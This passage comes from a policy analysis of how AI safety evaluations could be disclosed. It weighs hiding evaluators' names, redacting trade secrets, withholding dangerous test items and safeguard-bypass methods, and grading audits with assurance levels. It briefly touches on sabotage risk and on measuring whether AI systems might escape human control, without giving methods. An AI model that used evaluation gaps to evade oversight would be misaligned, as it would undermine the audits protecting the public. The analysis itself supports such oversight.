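The worked example included a customer with $100 million at stake that halved its own testing effort, from 0.5 to 0.25, when it saw a respected name. If the developer hides the name, the customer goes on testing in full. The effect depends on what the evaluator did:

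| | Defects found with the name public | Defects found with the name hidden | Effect of hiding the name on this customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator tested with an effort of 0.5 | 62.5% | 75% | About $0.6 million worse off |
| Evaluator did nothing | 25% | 50% | About $0.6 million better off |

The customer loses in the first case because it spends almost $1.9 million on extra testing that prevents only $1.25 million of expected losses. It should therefore want names hidden only if more than half of evaluators do nothing. In both cases, strangers whom the model could harm are safer when the name is hidden, because they benefit from the extra testing without paying for it.

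That calculation assumes that an evaluator works equally hard whether or not the public knows its name. An unnamed evaluator has no public reputation at stake, so the regulator would have to keep it diligent by checking its work. Studies of audit partners suggest that withholding the name might not matter much, but in those studies everyone already knew which accounting firm did the audit.

Hiding the name also doesn't protect the evaluator from pressure by the developer, which knows whom it hired. Without the name, readers lose their best way to find the evaluator's own account.

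Publishing the evaluator's name after a delay would keep part of the benefit. Customers would make their first decisions without relying on it, and the evaluator would know that the public would eventually learn who did the work. But models are soon replaced. With a six-month delay, customers would have learned who tested Sol only after many had moved to Astra. The name would still help people judge the evaluator's record.

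A more promising variation is to publish the findings and methods immediately and the evaluator's name later, so that readers have to judge the work itself. Until then, readers would need some assurance from the regulator that the evaluator was competent and independent. No AI developer or regulator appears to have tried this.

### Dangerous tests and trade secrets

ISED identifies three kinds of evaluation details that would be harmful to publish in full: questions and answers that explain how to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, methods that get past a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers could use to train their next models.

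Evaluators can still explain what they did. For a virology test, an evaluator could publish the number of questions, who wrote and checked them, and how human experts scored, along with harmless made-up examples. ISED suggests sending the details of a successful attack on a model to its developer and to trusted government bodies, but not to the public. It also suggests withholding a large share of any questions that might end up in training data, because a developer can use even a few published questions to generate many similar ones.

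An evaluator that spent months inventing a test can keep charging developers to run it if the questions stay secret, because competitors can't copy it. But secrecy also makes it hard for anyone else to check whether the questions are any good.

Developers' commercial secrets cause more disagreement. Anthropic says there is information it can't share publicly for commercial reasons, such as details about computing power and training, but those details can also be relevant to risk. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that this overlap had led to disputes and redactions, according to NDTV.

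METR's work on the pace of research at Anthropic shows how redactions can make an evaluation harder for outsiders to check. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic supplied internal data and let METR interview its staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News, redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. In the accompanying review of the risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider who wanted to check how close the models were to that threshold would need the kind of detail that a developer prefers to keep private.

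A developer could also call an embarrassing finding a trade secret. The best protection so far is METR's right to disclose that a redaction took place and whether it affected the conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the report's argument and the redactions Anthropic made for the public version. Readers who know that something is missing can ask why, much as investors do in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model when they know that a company has a rating it hasn't published.

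People who study these risks disagree about how far readers should accept a conclusion when they can't see the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that transparency alone can't produce justified trust, because many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies in effect that the experts don't have reliable methods yet. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims about it that an auditor could confirm or reject. She doubts that safety standards can develop while everybody relies on opaque judgement.

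Cotra's argument is strongest for the risks she has in mind, such as loss of control. An accountant who confirms a bank balance doesn't need to show the public the bank statement, because other accountants would reach the same answer. Two experts on loss of control might disagree, so their reasoning deserves to be published even when it reveals something about the developer. Readers lose much less if the evaluator keeps a well-tested set of biology questions private. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the general question of what to share as still open.

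Keeping a report confidential also creates a risk that someone will steal it. In March 2026 attackers stole a digital key METR used to access public AI models, and used a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. Sending a full report to 50 qualified readers would create 50 more places it could be stolen from.

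### Could a grade replace the details?

Most customers won't read a long report, so a simple grade is tempting. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many contributors include staff at METR, Apollo and AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies more on what the developer provides and can mainly judge a particular system. The paper recommends this as a starting point for all frontier AI.
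- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the developer's word and looks at risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out the possibility that the developer had deceived it in any way that mattered.

METR's October review would probably rate low on this scale because it relied on a document that Anthropic wrote. Readers would have learned something from the grade that they could not learn from METR's name.

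A grade can also lead to more testing than full disclosure would. In the worked example, a developer whose customers could see the exact testing effort chose 0.3. Suppose customers can see only whether the testing reached a pass mark of 0.5, and someone reliable checks this. Reaching the mark would cost the developer $2.5 million and earn back $3 million through higher prices, whereas without the grade it would earn back nothing. The developer would therefore choose 0.5, the best level for its customers as a group.

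The pass mark must be neither too low nor too high. With a mark of 0.1, the developer would buy exactly that much effort, because customers couldn't see any extra. With a mark above 0.6, the test would cost more than the developer could recover, so it wouldn't buy one.

Customers may treat the grade as they now treat the evaluator's name. An AAL measures the strength of the audit, not the safety of the model, so an auditor could do excellent AAL-2 work and conclude that a model is dangerous. A hurried buyer who saw "AAL-2" in an advertisement might easily mistake it for a safety rating. Investors who bought triple-A mortgage securities seem to have looked least closely where the grade was highest, and a purchasing department that requires "AAL-1 or above" could do the same.

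*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". It recommends that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those no longer hold, since a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A label short enough for an advertisement could also carry the verdict and an expiry date, such as "AAL-1, risk probably low, developer's argument inadequate, valid until the next model."

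### How the designs compare

Publishing the scope, terms and main findings of each evaluation, together with a full list of evaluators, probably offers the most benefit relative to its drawbacks. It doesn't require publishing dangerous tests. A record of problems that evaluators missed would be more valuable in the long run, but it needs someone independent to keep it and several years of results.

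In the table, "evidence" means that people have observed the effect in AI evaluation or a similar activity, and "inference" means that it follows from a model or an argument. Free-riding includes reading an evaluation without paying for it and cutting one's own tests because of somebody else's. The security ratings compare each design with publishing only a name.

| Design | Free-riding | Testing effort | Evaluator shopping | Public benefit | Security |
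|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, time and findings beside the name | More reading without paying, but better-informed reliance (inference) | Higher (inference) | Little change (inference) | High (evidence: METR's October review) | Some risk unless evaluators withhold dangerous details (inference) |
| Payment, access and control over publication | Little change (inference) | Slightly higher (inference) | Slightly less (inference) | Moderate (evidence: METR's statements of terms) | Little risk (inference) |
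| Every evaluator listed | Little change (inference) | Unclear, since developers may commission fewer private tests (inference) | Much less (inference from a model of credit ratings) | Moderate (inference) | Little risk (inference) |
| Separate results and a record of misses | More reading without paying (inference) | Higher (inference) | Less, if the list is complete (inference) | High (evidence: testers' benchmark scores often differ) | Some risk, because misses can reveal weaknesses (inference) |
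| Full report for qualified readers, summary for everyone | Less only if readers pay (inference) | Higher only if their fees fund more testing (inference) | Little change (inference) | Moderate with a frank summary, otherwise low (inference) | Some risk of leaks, but less than with full publication (inference) |
| Name for the regulator only, or published later | Less reliance on the name (inference) | Probably lower unless the regulator checks the work (inference) | Depends on the regulator (inference) | Low at first, higher once the name is public (inference) | Slightly safer, because attackers don't know whom to target (inference) |
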